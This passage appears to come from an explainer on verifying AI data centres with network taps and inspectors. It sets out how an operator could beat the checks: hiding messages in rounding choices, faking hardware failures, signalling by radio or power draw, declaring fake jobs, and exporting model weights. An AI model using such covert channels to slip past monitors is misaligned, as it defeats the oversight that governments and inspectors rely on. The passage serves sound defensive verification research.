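The largest remaining gap is in the answers themselves. Because of rounding differences, an inspector may have to accept more than one possible output, and an operator can hide a message in the choice. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, the total is

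200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. That assumes full use of every GPU and complete control over the answers. Exact reproduction of each output would nearly close the gap, which is why the rounding problem matters so much.

An operator could also fake hardware failures and encode information in where each answer breaks off. At a normal failure rate, this would leak about 1,000 bits (125 bytes) a day, which is too little to export a model but enough to send the conclusion of a secret analysis.

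A machine could also bypass the cables by signalling by radio or through small changes in its power use. Cankaya suggests radio jammers and power-line filters, and thinks holding these channels below a few thousand bits a second is more realistic than blocking them completely. The design places no limit on hidden information coming in.

To find secret work whose results stay in the building, the verifier has to account for the chips' time. Re-running samples helps, as it does with a power meter, by showing how much computing the declared work needed. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could declare the same job several times, or declare useless steps it never ran, and use the freed time for other work.

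### Cost, readiness and undeclared data centres

Most of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 specialized devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Hard drives for the operator's archive would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. Cankaya thinks that to be accepted, the whole system will have to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%.

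Nobody has yet tested the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, about one eight-thousandth of the traffic in their example. Cankaya also lists basic open questions, including how to install the taps securely, how to power the facility without creating a leak, and where to put the verifier's own equipment.

The design is less developed for training than for serving users. In training, most of the revealing data moves between chips and never reaches the outside connection. A verifier would have to either treat the training cluster as one sealed unit or sample the much faster links inside it. Engineers are still testing whether optical splitters can work at those speeds.

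Taps also can't monitor a building that the verifier doesn't know about, and Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared data centres from their design. Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly collect a large number. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors confirm the owners and locations of random samples of chips until the chips are destroyed, and would add intelligence work and protected channels for whistleblowers. Chips already sold are the hardest to track because inspectors would first have to find them.
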